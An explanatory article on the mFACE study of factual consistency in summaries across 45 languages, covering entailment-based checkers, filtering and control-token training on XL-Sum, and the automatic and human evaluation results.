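# mFACE: Roee Aharoni and colleagues on factual consistency in multilingual summarization

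## Before mFACE: checking summaries by entailment, mostly in English (2018 to 2022)

mFACE is a study of how to keep automatic news summaries to the facts in their source articles, in 45 languages instead of English alone. Roee Aharoni, Shashi Narayan and four colleagues at Google posted it in December 2022 as *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, and it appeared in July 2023 in Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They built a checker, a model that estimates whether an article supports a summary, and used its verdicts to decide how a second model should learn to summarize. The idea of such a checker, and most of the evidence that it works, came from earlier research on English.

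### Fluent summaries with unsupported facts

An extractive summarizer copies sentences or fragments from the article and joins them together. An abstractive summarizer writes new sentences, which lets it paraphrase and compress but also leaves room for errors. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) observed in *FEQA* that extractive systems are largely faithful because they copy. Factual errors become more frequent as a summary shares fewer words with its source.

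An invented article might read, "The council voted on Tuesday to close the harbour bridge in March. Ada Finch, who voted against the closure, said the ferry could not cope." A summarizer might produce "Ada Finch has voted to close the harbour bridge", which takes all its words of substance from the article but reverses her vote. Or it might produce "The council will close the 90-year-old harbour bridge in March", which adds the bridge's age. Both summaries are fluent, and a reader without the article could not spot either error.

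Researchers call such unsupported content hallucination. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called it intrinsic when it distorts material in the article and extrinsic when it adds material the article doesn't contain. They traced part of the problem to training. A summarizer usually learns by raising the probability of each word in a human-written reference summary, and that objective does not reward support from the article. If the references include details that aren't in the article, the model learns to add such details too.

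The errors were common. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Faithful to the Original*, found fake facts in nearly 30% of the outputs of a leading system of the time. Maynez and colleagues then asked three annotators to mark unsupported words in summaries of 500 BBC articles. For each of the four systems they tested, more than 70% of the summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators had marked. Additions far outnumbered distortions, and over 90% of the additions were false. Of the journalists' own summaries, 76.9% also contained something the article did not support, though the researchers presumed these details were true.

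### Consistency with the source is a different thing from truth

That last result depends on what counts as an error. Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may bring in background knowledge as long as the result is correct. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, took the stricter view that mFACE inherited. They called a text factually consistent if all the factual information it conveys agrees with the source text, even if the source is wrong. Suppose the newspaper in the example reported that the council voted on Tuesday when it really voted on Wednesday. A summary that repeats the newspaper's mistake is then consistent, while one that gives the correct day is inconsistent. They chose the strict rule because judgements of truth vary with what the judge knows and believes, whereas everyone can check a summary against the same source.

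*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) put the rule in a form that human raters can apply. A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The test allows inference. If a passage gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968, a hearer can accept that he was 25 when it came out, even though the passage doesn't give his age.

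The raters first read the summary without the article and decide whether they can understand it. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at this stage, because raters who can see it tend to use it to make sense of an unclear summary. Those who understand the summary then see the article and answer yes or no to whether it supports all of the information in the summary. A single unsupported detail or misleading wording makes the answer no. The method does not assess whether the source itself is credible, which Rashkin and colleagues treated as a separate measurement. mFACE's raters later used the same definition.

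### Why word overlap fails and entailment might work

The usual automatic score for summaries, ROUGE, counts the words and word sequences that a generated summary shares with a reference summary. Suppose the reference for the invented article is "The council has voted to close the harbour bridge". The distorted summary, "Ada Finch has voted to close the harbour bridge", shares seven of its nine words with the reference, in the same order. A faithful paraphrase, such as "The crossing will shut in March, councillors decided", shares only one. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, made the same point with two sentences about being and not being on holiday in Hawaii, which have nearly identical wording but opposite meanings. ROUGE also doesn't compare the summary with the article, so when a reference contains an unsupported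 detail, a summarizer scores higher by repeating it.

Natural language inference (NLI) comes closer to the question. The task is to decide whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The examples in Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), *XNLI*, are short. In one, "You don't have to stay there" entails "You can leave". In another, a Russian premise that "we" have been doing something for 85 years contradicts the hypothesis that "we" have only just begun.

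When an NLI model checks a summary, the article is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis. In the harbour example, the article contradicts the claim about Ada Finch's vote and is neutral about the bridge's age. The article entails neither summary, so both fail. The model outputs a probability of entailment, which can serve directly as a consistency score without a reference summary.

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, found that off-the-shelf NLI models were not yet good enough to detect errors in summaries. Maynez and colleagues got a more encouraging result from an entailment model trained only on pairs of single sentences. They measured how closely its scores rose and fell with human judgements of faithfulness, using correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. The entailment scores had a moderate correlation of 0.43, compared with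 0.16 to 0.20 for the versions of ROUGE.

They also used the entailment score to choose among four systems' summaries for each article, which raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% for the best single system to 31.5%. ROUGE fell, partly because three of the four systems had lower ROUGE scores to begin with. They warned that a system can get a high entailment score by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails. This warning applies to every later use of the idea, because a high score does not establish that a summary is useful.

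One explanation for the early failures was that NLI datasets mostly pair single sentences, while a news article contains many. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) split both article and summary into sentences and scored each article sentence against each summary sentence. The simplest version takes the highest score for each summary sentence and averages them. Another trains a small network to combine the pair scores. The network version reached 74.4% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries) across six datasets, five points above earlier methods.

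The main alternative to entailment was question answering. A checker of this kind generates questions from the summary, such as "Who voted to close the bridge?", and looks for the answers in the article. It then compares them with the summary's answers. The summary's score drops if the article gives a different answer or none.

### TRUE: the checkers on one scale

By 2022 there were many consistency checkers, but their developers had mostly tested them on different datasets with different labels. Honovich and colleagues gathered 11 English datasets in which people had judged consistency. Five covered summarization, three covered dialogue, two covered checking claims against evidence, and one covered paraphrase. They converted each judgement to a single yes or no for the whole text. For example, where experts had rated summaries from 1 to 5, a summary counted as consistent only if every expert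 gave it a 5.

This conversion can halve the share of summaries judged consistent. Under majority voting, only 10.2% of the BBC summaries from Maynez and colleagues' study counted as consistent. The original analysis counted a word as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked it, and it found 20.7% to 26.9% of summaries faithful, depending on the system.

Earlier comparisons often measured whether a checker ranked whole summarization systems in the same order as people did, which is little help for filtering out individual bad summaries. Honovich and colleagues therefore reported ROC AUC, the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen consistent text higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Guessing gives 0.5, or 50 on the study's scale, and the measure doesn't require choosing a cut-off.

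| Checker | How it scores a text | Average ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Large entailment model | NLI on the whole source at once | 81.5 |
| SummaC | NLI on pairs of sentences | 81.4 |
| Q² | questions and answers | 80.7 |
| BARTScore | probability of the text under a language model | 72.2 |
| Token F1 | word overlap with the source | 63.8 |
| First three combined | average of their scores | 86.0 |

The averages cover nine datasets because SummaC's model was trained on material from the other two. Three checkers scored well above the rest, and combining them adds another 4.5 points, so they evidently make different mistakes. The three have similar averages, but the large entailment model did better than the other two on both datasets of BBC summaries, the kind of text mFACE would use. It scored 77.9 and 83.8, against 71.3 and 78.1 for SummaC and 68.7 and 70.9 for Q². So sentence-splitting was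 not essential once the model was large enough. This model had 11 billion parameters, and a smaller version scored 4.7 points lower on average.

All three leading checkers did worse on sources of more than about 200 words, and all three could miss a single wrong detail in an otherwise accurate text. Some of the human labels were also wrong. When Honovich and colleagues inspected 80 cases that all three checkers had got wrong, they found annotation errors in 35, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100. An AUC in the low eighties is good enough to make filtering worthwhile, but a filter will still discard some sound summaries and keep some bad ones. All of these figures are for English.

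### From English to 45 languages

mFACE brought together researchers who had worked on translation and on factual consistency. Aharoni, a research scientist in Tel Aviv according to Google Research's staff page *Roee Aharoni*, had worked on translation before he turned to consistency. In *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Aharoni, Johnson and Firat (2019) trained a single model to translate up to 102 languages to and from English, and found such models effective for languages with little data. Aharoni's publication list in the ACL Anthology also includes the original paper on Q², so he had helped to develop one of the leading question-answering checkers as well as the benchmark that compared it with entailment. Narayan, who shares first authorship of mFACE with Aharoni, had been joint first author of the 2020 hallucination study with Joshua Maynez, another mFACE co-author.

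TRUE gave Aharoni and colleagues little reason to prefer entailment to question answering on accuracy alone. They say they chose entailment "opportunistically", because multilingual data for it existed. A question-answering checker needs one model to write questions and another to answer them, and resources to train either were scarce outside English. For NLI, there was XNLI, a dataset for which Conneau and colleagues collected 7,500 English examples and paid professionals to translate them into 14 more languages, including Swahili and Urdu, keeping the English labels. To check whether the labels still held after translation, they had two bilingual annotators judge 100 examples each in English and French. The annotators recovered the agreed label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French, so translation seems to have affected the labels little, at least for French.

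The summaries came from *XL-Sum*, about one million BBC articles that Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2021) collected in what they counted as 44 languages. mFACE has 45 sets because it separates simplified from traditional Chinese. The number of articles ranges from 301,444 in English to 1,101 in Scottish Gaelic, and more than two thirds of the languages have fewer than 15,000.

BBC articles usually open with one or two sentences in bold that tell the main story. Hasan and colleagues' program cut out that paragraph to use as the summary and kept the rest as the article. But journalists wrote these openings as part of the piece, not as summaries for a dataset. A journalist who introduces "President-elect Joe Biden" in the first line can write "Mr Biden" from then on, and once the program removes that line, the name "Joe" no longer appears in the article.

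Hasan and colleagues had two evaluators judge around 250 article-summary pairs in each of ten languages. Almost no summary contradicted its article. But in about a third of the pairs, from 25% in Arabic to 43% in Spanish, at least one evaluator found information in the summary that a reader could not infer from the article. In more than three quarters of these cases, the extra information was a first name, a job title or a spelled-out acronym.

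These details are harmless to a newspaper reader, and nearly all of them are presumably true. But they are still unsupported under the strict definition, and a summarizer trained on them cannot distinguish a journalist's knowledge from invention. Given an article about a "Mr Goldsmith", it may add a first name, whether or not the name is right. Maynez and colleagues found that one of their systems had called the London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith".

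## The multilingual checker and the two training methods (December 2022)

The entailment model that did best on BBC summaries in TRUE was T5, an English language model from Google that Honovich and colleagues had trained further on NLI examples. Aharoni and colleagues trained mT5, the multilingual version of T5, in the same way. They ran the resulting checker on all the training data in XL-Sum and used the results in two training methods. One removes the article-summary pairs that fail the check, and the other keeps them but labels them as failures.

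### Building the checker

In *mT5*, Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) trained their model on web pages in 101 languages. They hid 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage, and the model learned to fill the gaps. The web has about 60,000 times as many usable pages in English as in Yoruba, so they sampled languages with fewer pages more heavily, and English ended up with only 28 times as many training examples. The largest version, mT5-XXL, has 13 billion parameters. It takes in text and produces text whatever the task, so Aharoni and colleagues could use it both to write summaries and to check them.

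To make a checker, they fine-tuned mT5-XXL (trained it further on a specific task) on two NLI datasets. The larger, ANLI, has about 162,000 training examples, all in English. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected them for *Adversarial NLI* by giving people a passage and a label, and asking for a hypothesis that fitted the label but that an existing model would misclassify. One passage defined melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. A writer offered "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model wrongly classified it as entailed. Inconsistent summaries often have this same mix of familiar words and one wrong detail. The passages are also several sentences long, and some come from news.

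The examples in other languages came from XNLI. Aharoni and colleagues trained on its development set, a portion meant for tuning models, because professionals had translated it, while XNLI's training set was machine-translated. The development set has about 37,000 examples in 15 languages, but they all come from the same 2,500 or so English originals. With ANLI added, only about one example in six is in a language other than English.

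NLI datasets have three labels, but the checker needs only two. Aharoni and colleagues kept entailment as the positive class and merged neutral and contradiction into a negative class. The distinction between those two is unnecessary because a consistency checker should reject the summary in either case.

The input to the checker is the article *d* followed by the summary *s*, and the output is one token that stands for the class. To score a pair, Aharoni and colleagues measured the probability that the model gives to the positive token:

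score(*d*, *s*) ≈ *p*(*d* entails *s*)

The score runs from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.55 and 0.95 both count as entailment, but the second is a more confident verdict.

### Whole articles and languages without NLI data

Laban and colleagues had split articles into sentences before checking summaries against them. Aharoni and colleagues gave the checker the whole article, to avoid losing context. For example, an article's first sentence might say that the council is closing the harbour bridge, and its second that Ada Finch voted against "the closure". The summary "Ada Finch opposed closing the harbour bridge" follows from the two sentences together but from neither alone, so a checker that scores one article sentence at a time could reject it.

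Accuracy tends to fall as inputs get longer, and whole articles are long. The fall was tolerable in English, where the large entailment model in *TRUE* kept a ROC AUC above 82 even on sources of more than 500 tokens. But none of the checker's NLI training paired a long non-English text with a hypothesis, because the premises in XNLI are single sentences that average between 17 and 28 tokens, depending on the language.

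XNLI covers the languages of 13 of the 45 XL-Sum sets, so the checker had no NLI training in the languages of the other 32. Aharoni and colleagues assumed that it would generalize to them because mT5 had already learned from text in 101 languages.

Xue and colleagues' results give this assumption some support. They fine-tuned mT5-XXL only on English NLI examples and tested it in all 15 XNLI languages. It chose the right label out of three 91.6% of the time in English, 80.3% in Swahili and 79.8% in Urdu. When they added machine-translated training examples in every language, accuracy rose by four points in both Swahili and Urdu. So most of the skill carried over from English without examples in the target language.

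But mT5 had been trained on plenty of text in Swahili and Urdu before fine-tuning. Xue and colleagues' list of its training languages doesn't include Kirundi, Oromo, Tigrinya or West African Pidgin, all of which are in XL-Sum. Related languages may help the checker somewhat, such as English for Pidgin or Amharic for Tigrinya, but the case for transfer is weakest for these four.

### Two tests of the checker

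On the XNLI test set, the checker averaged 90.0% accuracy, ranging from 86.3% in Urdu to 93.5% in English. The best average that Xue and colleagues had reported for mT5-XXL was 87.8%, but Aharoni and colleagues point out that the two figures are not comparable. Xue and colleagues' model had to choose among three labels, so confusing neutral with contradiction counted as an error, which is not possible with the checker's two labels. A model that always answered "not entailed" would get about two thirds of the examples right, while a three-label model that always gave the same answer would get about one third right.

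The second test was TRUE, where the checker's ROC AUC averaged 82.4 over all 11 datasets. The English-only T5 model averaged 83.1 according to mFACE's appendix and 83.4 according to its main text. On the two sets of BBC summaries, the multilingual checker scored 77.2 and 84.5, against 77.9 and 83.8 for T5. The largest drop, from 80.5 to 75.6, was on a set of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Overall, moving to a multilingual model reduced accuracy in English only slightly.

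Neither test covers the checker's task in 44 of the 45 sets, which was to judge summaries of full-length articles in languages other than English. XNLI is multilingual, but its texts are short, and the checker had trained on other examples from the same source in every XNLI language. The full-length articles in TRUE are all in English.

### What the checker found in XL-Sum

Aharoni and colleagues scored every training pair in XL-Sum and counted a summary as entailed if its score was above 0.5. On average across the 45 sets, 41.37% of summaries passed, ranging from 28.29% in Punjabi to 68.96% in Japanese. More than half passed in seven sets: Japanese, English (60.00%), Indonesian, Nepali, Tamil and the two Chinese sets. Aharoni and colleagues mention only English, Japanese and Nepali in the text, but their table shows all seven. About 47% of the roughly 1.1 million pairs passed overall, which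 is higher than the average across sets because the English set is large and has an above-average pass rate.

Pass rates were at least similar across scripts. XL-Sum has Serbian sets of almost identical size in Cyrillic and Latin letters, and 31.08% of summaries passed in one and 30.61% in the other. The rates for the two Chinese sets also differ by no more than a quarter of a percentage point. Pass rates were not much lower in languages without NLI data, averaging 40.5%, compared with 44.3% in the 13 sets with it. However, similar pass rates don't show that the individual verdicts are right.

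Aharoni and colleagues called the numbers "strikingly low" and offered two explanations. The first was that news headlines can be clickbait or include details that the article doesn't mention. Clickbait is an unlikely cause here because the summaries in XL-Sum are opening paragraphs, not headlines, but extra details do contribute, as Hasan and colleagues had found.

The second explanation was that the checker makes mistakes, since XL-Sum may differ from the data used in the checker's two tests. Hasan and colleagues' human evaluation of ten languages allows a rough comparison. The middle column below gives the share of summaries in which neither evaluator found information that a reader could not infer from the article.

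| Language | No added information, according to human evaluators | Entailed, according to the checker |
|---|---|---|
| English | 62.6% | 60.0% |
| Chinese (simplified for the checker) | 70.4% | 50.8% |
| Indonesian | 72.4% | 52.5% |
| Bengali | 73.2% | 48.6% |
| Arabic | 74.7% | 45.2% |
| Hindi | 68.6% | 43.7% |
| Russian | 61.4% | 40.5% |
| Portuguese | 61.5% | 40.2% |
| French | 73.3% | 37.0% |
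| Spanish | 57.1% | 35.3% |

The two columns nearly agree in English. In the other nine languages, the checker's figure is between 20 and 36 points lower. This suggests that the checker rejects many sound summaries outside English. Missing NLI data can't fully explain the gaps, because the widest are in French and Arabic, which XNLI includes.

The comparison is limited because Hasan and colleagues' evaluators saw only a small sample and answered this question only if the summary conveyed what the article was about. Raters also differ in strictness, and those in mFACE's own human evaluation accepted even fewer of the journalists' summaries than the checker did. The low pass rates probably reflect both unsupported details and checker error, in proportions that vary by language.

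### Filtering the training data

Aharoni and colleagues then fine-tuned mT5-XXL as a summarizer in three versions, each a single model for all 45 sets. The Vanilla model learned from XL-Sum as it stands. The Filtered model learned only from pairs that passed the checker. If *D* is the full set of article-summary pairs, the filtered set is

*D*⁺ = {(*d*, *s*) in *D* : *p*(*d* entails *s*) > 0.5}

The summarizer is otherwise trained as before to reproduce the reference summaries, but only on those that passed the checker. If an article mentions only "Mr Goldsmith" and the journalist's summary supplies his first name, a good checker removes the pair, so the summarizer trains on one fewer example of adding names from outside the article.

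Filtering removes training data, which especially hurts languages that have little to begin with. Only 557 of the 1,313 Scottish Gaelic training examples pass, so the Filtered model learns to summarize in that language from 42% of the original set. Punjabi loses an even larger share, dropping from 8,215 examples to 2,324. Filtering also raises the English share of the pairs from about 27% to 35%, because English summaries pass more often than most.

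Training one model on all the languages together should lessen the loss, because a language with few examples can benefit from the others. Hasan and colleagues had tested this with a smaller mT5 on five languages. In all five, the model trained on all of XL-Sum had higher ROUGE scores than a model trained on that language alone. In Swahili, for example, the ROUGE score for shared word pairs rose from 15.97 to 18.16.

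### Labelling the data instead of discarding it

The Controlled model is trained on every pair. Aharoni and colleagues put an "entailed" marker in front of each training article whose summary scored above 0.5, and a "not entailed" marker in front of the rest. The markers are two spare tokens from mT5's vocabulary, and the model learns what they mean only from the summaries that follow them. After training, the researchers put the "entailed" marker in front of every new article.

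A little probability shows why this might work. Write *E* for entailed and *N* for not entailed. The Vanilla model learns a mixture of two ways of summarizing:

*p*(*s* | *d*) = *p*(*E* | *d*) · *p*(*s* | *d*, *E*) + *p*(*N* | *d*) · *p*(*s* | *d*, *N*)

About 72% of the Punjabi examples belong to the second part, so the model learns mostly from summaries that the checker rejected. The marker shows which part each example belongs to, so the Controlled model can learn the two separately, and the "entailed" marker then selects *p*(*s* | *d*, *E*) alone. The Filtered model is also meant to learn this distribution, but only from the examples in *E*. The Controlled model can use the remaining examples as well, to learn how to write in Punjabi and which parts of an article matter. In Scottish Gaelic, it has 756 more examples to learn from than the Filtered model.

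This advantage depends on the accuracy of the labels. Aharoni and colleagues warned that the Controlled model might be more sensitive to the checker's mistakes, because the noisy examples stay in the training data. When the checker wrongly accepts a summary, it harms both models in similar ways. The Filtered model trains on an unsupported detail, and the Controlled model learns to associate one with the "entailed" marker. When the checker wrongly rejects a sound summary, filtering only loses the example, but the Controlled model sees a faithful summary after the "not entailed" marker, which blurs the distinction between the two markers. If the labels were random, the Controlled model would learn to ignore the markers and end up much like the Vanilla model.

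If Hasan and colleagues' evaluators were right, about 6,400 of the 8,697 French summaries were sound, but only 3,214 passed the checker. Filtering would then have discarded more than 3,000 good summaries, and the Controlled model would have been trained on them with the wrong label.

Some errors in the checker would affect both methods equally. For example, if it favours summaries that copy the article's wording, the summarizer learns to copy under either method. Both methods also reduce the checker's score to a yes or no, so they treat a summary scoring 0.51 the same as one scoring 0.99. Loss weighting or reinforcement learning could use that difference.

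## What the automatic scores and the human raters showed

Aharoni and colleagues trained the Vanilla, Filtered and Controlled models once each and scored saved checkpoints on XL-Sum's development set during training. For each model, they kept the checkpoint with the best average ROUGE and the one with the best average NLI score (the percentage of summaries that the checker accepts). They then ran all six checkpoints on a separate test set.

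Aharoni and colleagues added three baselines. The Random model trained on randomly drawn examples, as many in each language as had passed the filter, which separates the effect of cleaner data from that of a smaller dataset. The Self-ROUGE model trained on the same number of examples, chosen because their summaries shared the most wording with their articles. The third was the much smaller mT5-Base summarizer from Hasan and colleagues.

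The tests used ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of tokens that two texts share in the same order. Aharoni and colleagues used mT5's tokens because many of the languages lack software for splitting text into words.

| Model | Checkpoint | Training steps | ROUGE | NLI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | best ROUGE | 15,000 | 33.65 | 64.30 |
| Vanilla | best NLI | 3,600 | 33.18 | 67.82 |
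| Filtered | best ROUGE | 12,000 | 34.00 | 72.17 |
| Filtered | best NLI | 2,200 | 32.98 | 76.49 |
| Controlled | best ROUGE | 8,800 | 33.00 | 72.17 |
| Controlled | best NLI | 3,400 | 33.28 | 71.38 |
| Random | best ROUGE | – | 33.44 | 69.62 |
| Self-ROUGE | best ROUGE | – | 33.12 | 67.39 |
| mT5-Base | – | – | 31.85 | 53.41 |

The main automatic result is that the Filtered model, at its best-NLI checkpoint, scored 12.19 points higher on NLI than a summarizer trained the usual way (Vanilla, best ROUGE). Filtered had the highest NLI score in 42 of the 45 sets according to the paper's table, although the figure in its text is 43. The Controlled model scored highest in the other three, French, Japanese and Portuguese.

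ROUGE stayed between 32.98 and 34.00 for all six checkpoints. This is a good result because the references contain many unsupported details, so a model that stops adding such details could easily have lost overlap with them. The Filtered model lost little or no overlap, even though it was trained on less than half of the data.

Smaller differences in the table are less dependable. Filtered and Controlled tie at 72.17 on the test set, but the same two checkpoints scored 63.91 and 58.59 on the development set. Controlled's best-NLI checkpoint was almost three points ahead of its best-ROUGE checkpoint on the development set and slightly behind it on the test set. Each model was trained only once, so the results don't show how much of a one- or two-point difference would recur in a second run.

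### One checker in three roles

mFACE used the same entailment model to filter the training data, choose the best-NLI checkpoints and compute the final NLI scores. If that model gives higher scores to summaries that copy the article's wording, the Filtered model would learn to copy, the choice of checkpoint would select for copying again, and the NLI score would rise by more than faithfulness does.

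Machine translation has the same problem. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 80,000 translation examples, chosen from a pool of 10 million either at random or with one of three automatic quality metrics. In English-to-Chinese translation, the model trained on each metric's selection scored highest on that metric. But the filtered models also scored above the random one on nearly all the other metrics, including BLEU, a word-overlap score not used in the selection. Pombal and colleagues concluded that filtering helped, but that interference made it hard to tell which filter was best. They found much stronger distortion when they used a metric to choose among finished translations than when they used it only to select training data.

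If summarization behaves similarly, the gain in mFACE's NLI score probably reflects a real improvement in consistency but overstates its size. The Random baseline is another reason for caution. It scored 69.62, 5.32 points above Vanilla. That gain is about two thirds of the 7.87 points that Filtered gained at its best-ROUGE checkpoint. Cleaner data can't explain Random's gain, because a random subset contains roughly the same proportion of unsupported summaries as the full data in each language. In Kyrgyz, Random scored higher than Filtered, 75.01 to 67.99.

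One possible explanation is that the Random model reached its best ROUGE score sooner. Earlier checkpoints tend to score higher on faithfulness, and Vanilla gained 3.52 points when Aharoni and colleagues used the checkpoint at 3,600 steps instead of the one at 15,000.

English summarizers show a similar pattern. Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, saved models at ten stages of training and ran a factuality checker on their summaries of 800 articles. The models copied heavily at first. On XSum, an English dataset of BBC articles with many unsupported details in its reference summaries, copying soon fell to the level of the references and stayed there, while factual errors and ROUGE scores kept rising. Choosing a checkpoint by ROUGE therefore favours a late one, which has had more time to learn the errors.

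Whatever the cause, the Random model's improvement means that the comparison with Vanilla overstates how much the checker's selection raised the NLI score. Aharoni and colleagues didn't include the Random model in their human evaluation, so we can't tell whether people would have noticed its improvement.

### What the human raters found

The human ratings are the study's independent check on faithfulness. Aharoni and colleagues recruited 388 native speakers of the languages who were also proficient in English, because the instructions were in English. Each had to score at least 85% on a 25-question screening test, and they received feedback in two pilot rounds before the main study. For each language set, they rated summaries of 100 randomly chosen test articles. Each article had seven summaries, one from each of six checkpoints plus the reference, for a total of 31,500. Three people rated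 each summary.

The raters followed Rashkin and colleagues' two steps, judging each summary first for comprehensibility (labeled "quality" in the table) and then for attribution. They also said whether it was a good summary, which the study calls informativeness. An attribution score of 0.44 means that 44% of the answers about attribution were yes. The table's last column compares the length of the summaries with the length of the references.

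| Summaries | Quality | Attribution | Informativeness | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, best ROUGE | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Vanilla, best NLI | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Filtered, best ROUGE | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Filtered, best NLI | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Controlled, best ROUGE | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Controlled, best NLI | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
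| References | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The raters and the checker agreed on which of the six systems was best and which was worst. The raters gave the Filtered model's best-NLI checkpoint 0.52 and ordinary training 0.44, so they more often found the method's summaries faithful, although almost half of their answers for the best system were still no.

Filtering accounts for either five or two points of the eight-point gain, depending on which checkpoints are compared. Choosing the Vanilla model's checkpoint by NLI instead of ROUGE raises its score by three points without any filtering. Filtering adds five points when both models use their best-NLI checkpoints, but only two when both use their best-ROUGE checkpoints.

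Each average is taken over 4,500 summaries, so its standard error is at most 0.5/√4,500, or about 0.0075. The standard error of a difference between two systems is at most about 0.01, or one point. The gains of five and eight points are well above that, but the two-point gain could be partly chance. This calculation accounts only for variation from the choice of articles, and a second training run might shift the averages further.

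At the best-ROUGE checkpoints, raters accepted more of the Controlled model's summaries than of the Filtered model's (0.49 against 0.46), although the checker gave the two equal scores. The Controlled checkpoint came from step 8,800 and the Filtered one from step 12,000, so earlier stopping may again partly explain the difference. Still, the result counts against treating filtering as the better method in general, since it did better only when the checker's scores were used to choose the checkpoint.

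The checker and the raters also ranked the middle of the table differently. The checker scored Filtered at its best-ROUGE checkpoint more than four points above Vanilla at its best-NLI checkpoint, while the raters scored it one point below. The checker's acceptance rate exceeded the raters' by 20 to 21 points for the two Vanilla checkpoints and by 23 to 26 points for the four trained using its outputs. A few points of the improvement in NLI score therefore look like the kind of inflation that Pombal and colleagues described. The checker's agreement with people on individual summaries was also modest. In *TrueTeacher* (2023), a checker trained on the same two NLI datasets had an average ROC AUC of 71.6 on a portion of these ratings, compared with 82.4 for mFACE's checker on the English TRUE benchmark.

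The references had the lowest attribution, at 0.31, and the highest quality, at 0.88. The raters had to reject any name, title or figure that appeared only in the removed opening paragraph, even if it was true, so the low attribution score doesn't mean that BBC journalists are less accurate than a language model.

The informativeness score partly repeats the attribution score. The instructions define a good summary as one that captures the important information and presents it accurately, so an unsupported detail lowers both scores. For all seven kinds of summary, the informativeness score is between 84% and 87% of the attribution score. The references again score lowest, at 0.27, although their authors wrote them to tell the main story. Still, the Filtered model probably did not become faithful by making trivial statements, since the share of good summaries rose from 0.37 to 0.45.

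### Length and copying

Summary length explains little of the gain in attribution, although a summarizer could improve its attribution by writing shorter summaries, which make fewer claims. Aharoni and colleagues addressed this possibility by reporting the ratio of summary length to reference length. The shortest summaries, from the Controlled model's best-NLI checkpoint, had a ratio of 0.81 and scored lower on attribution than the longer ones from Filtered. The best-NLI checkpoints of Vanilla and Filtered allow a cleaner test because their ratios are almost identical, at 0.88 and 0.87, yet their attribution differs by five points. The Controlled model's best-ROUGE summaries were the longest and had the second-highest attribution.

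Copying is harder to rule out. Maynez and colleagues had warned that it can raise entailment scores. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) compared English systems and found that several methods for improving faithfulness did not consistently beat an ordinary model that copied as much. Aharoni and colleagues didn't measure how much their summaries copied, and ROUGE doesn't either. The early checkpoints are especially suspect because the models Goyal and colleagues followed copied most at the start of training. The Filtered model's best checkpoint came after 2,200 steps, the fewest of any.

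### Differences between languages

In the 13 sets whose languages have NLI data, attribution rose from 0.44 for Vanilla at its best-ROUGE checkpoint to 0.56 for Filtered at its best-NLI checkpoint. In the other 32, it rose from 0.44 to 0.51. Filtering helped even where the checker had no NLI examples in the language, though apparently less. The five-point difference between the gains is only about twice its standard error, and the first group also includes many of the languages with the most training articles.

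The results are less favourable for the best-ROUGE checkpoints. In the 32 sets without NLI data, Filtered raised the automatic NLI score from 64.97 to 71.63, but human-rated attribution rose only from 0.44 to 0.45. In the other 13 sets, attribution rose from 0.44 to 0.49.

Languages with small datasets still benefited despite losing training examples. When Aharoni and colleagues grouped the datasets by size, the full gain was nine points for the largest, seven for the middle group and nine for the smallest.

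Individual languages differ from one another far more than the group averages do. The next table gives the checker's pass rate for training references, the raters' acceptance rate for test references, and attribution for the two systems at either end of the main comparison.

| Language | Training references passed by checker | Test references accepted by raters | Vanilla, best ROUGE | Filtered, best NLI |
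|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 49% | 61% | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| French | 37% | 30% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| English | 60% | 30% | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Indonesian | 52% | 14% | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Arabic | 45% | 14% | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Japanese | 69% | 7% | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The checker and the raters disagreed most about Japanese. The checker passed a larger share of training summaries in Japanese than in any other language, while the raters accepted only 7% of the Japanese test references. Those are different samples, so comparing the two rates doesn't directly measure the checker's error. But the disagreement was just as wide for the summarizers' output, where the raters' 100 articles came from the same test set that the checker scored. The checker accepted 81.29% of the Filtered model's Japanese summaries at its best-NLI checkpoint, but the raters' attribution score was 0.19.

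Either the checker is very lenient in Japanese, one of the languages without NLI data, or the Japanese raters were unusually strict, or both. Strictness clearly varied in other languages. Hasan and colleagues' evaluators found no added information in about three quarters of the references in both Bengali and Arabic, whereas mFACE's raters accepted 61% in Bengali and 14% in Arabic. The 388 raters were spread over 45 sets, so each language's results depended on how a small panel read the instructions. The ratings therefore don't show that the summarizer is four times as faithful in Bengali as in Japanese. Comparisons between systems within a language are safer, because a strict panel marks all of them down.

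### A cholera outbreak in four summaries

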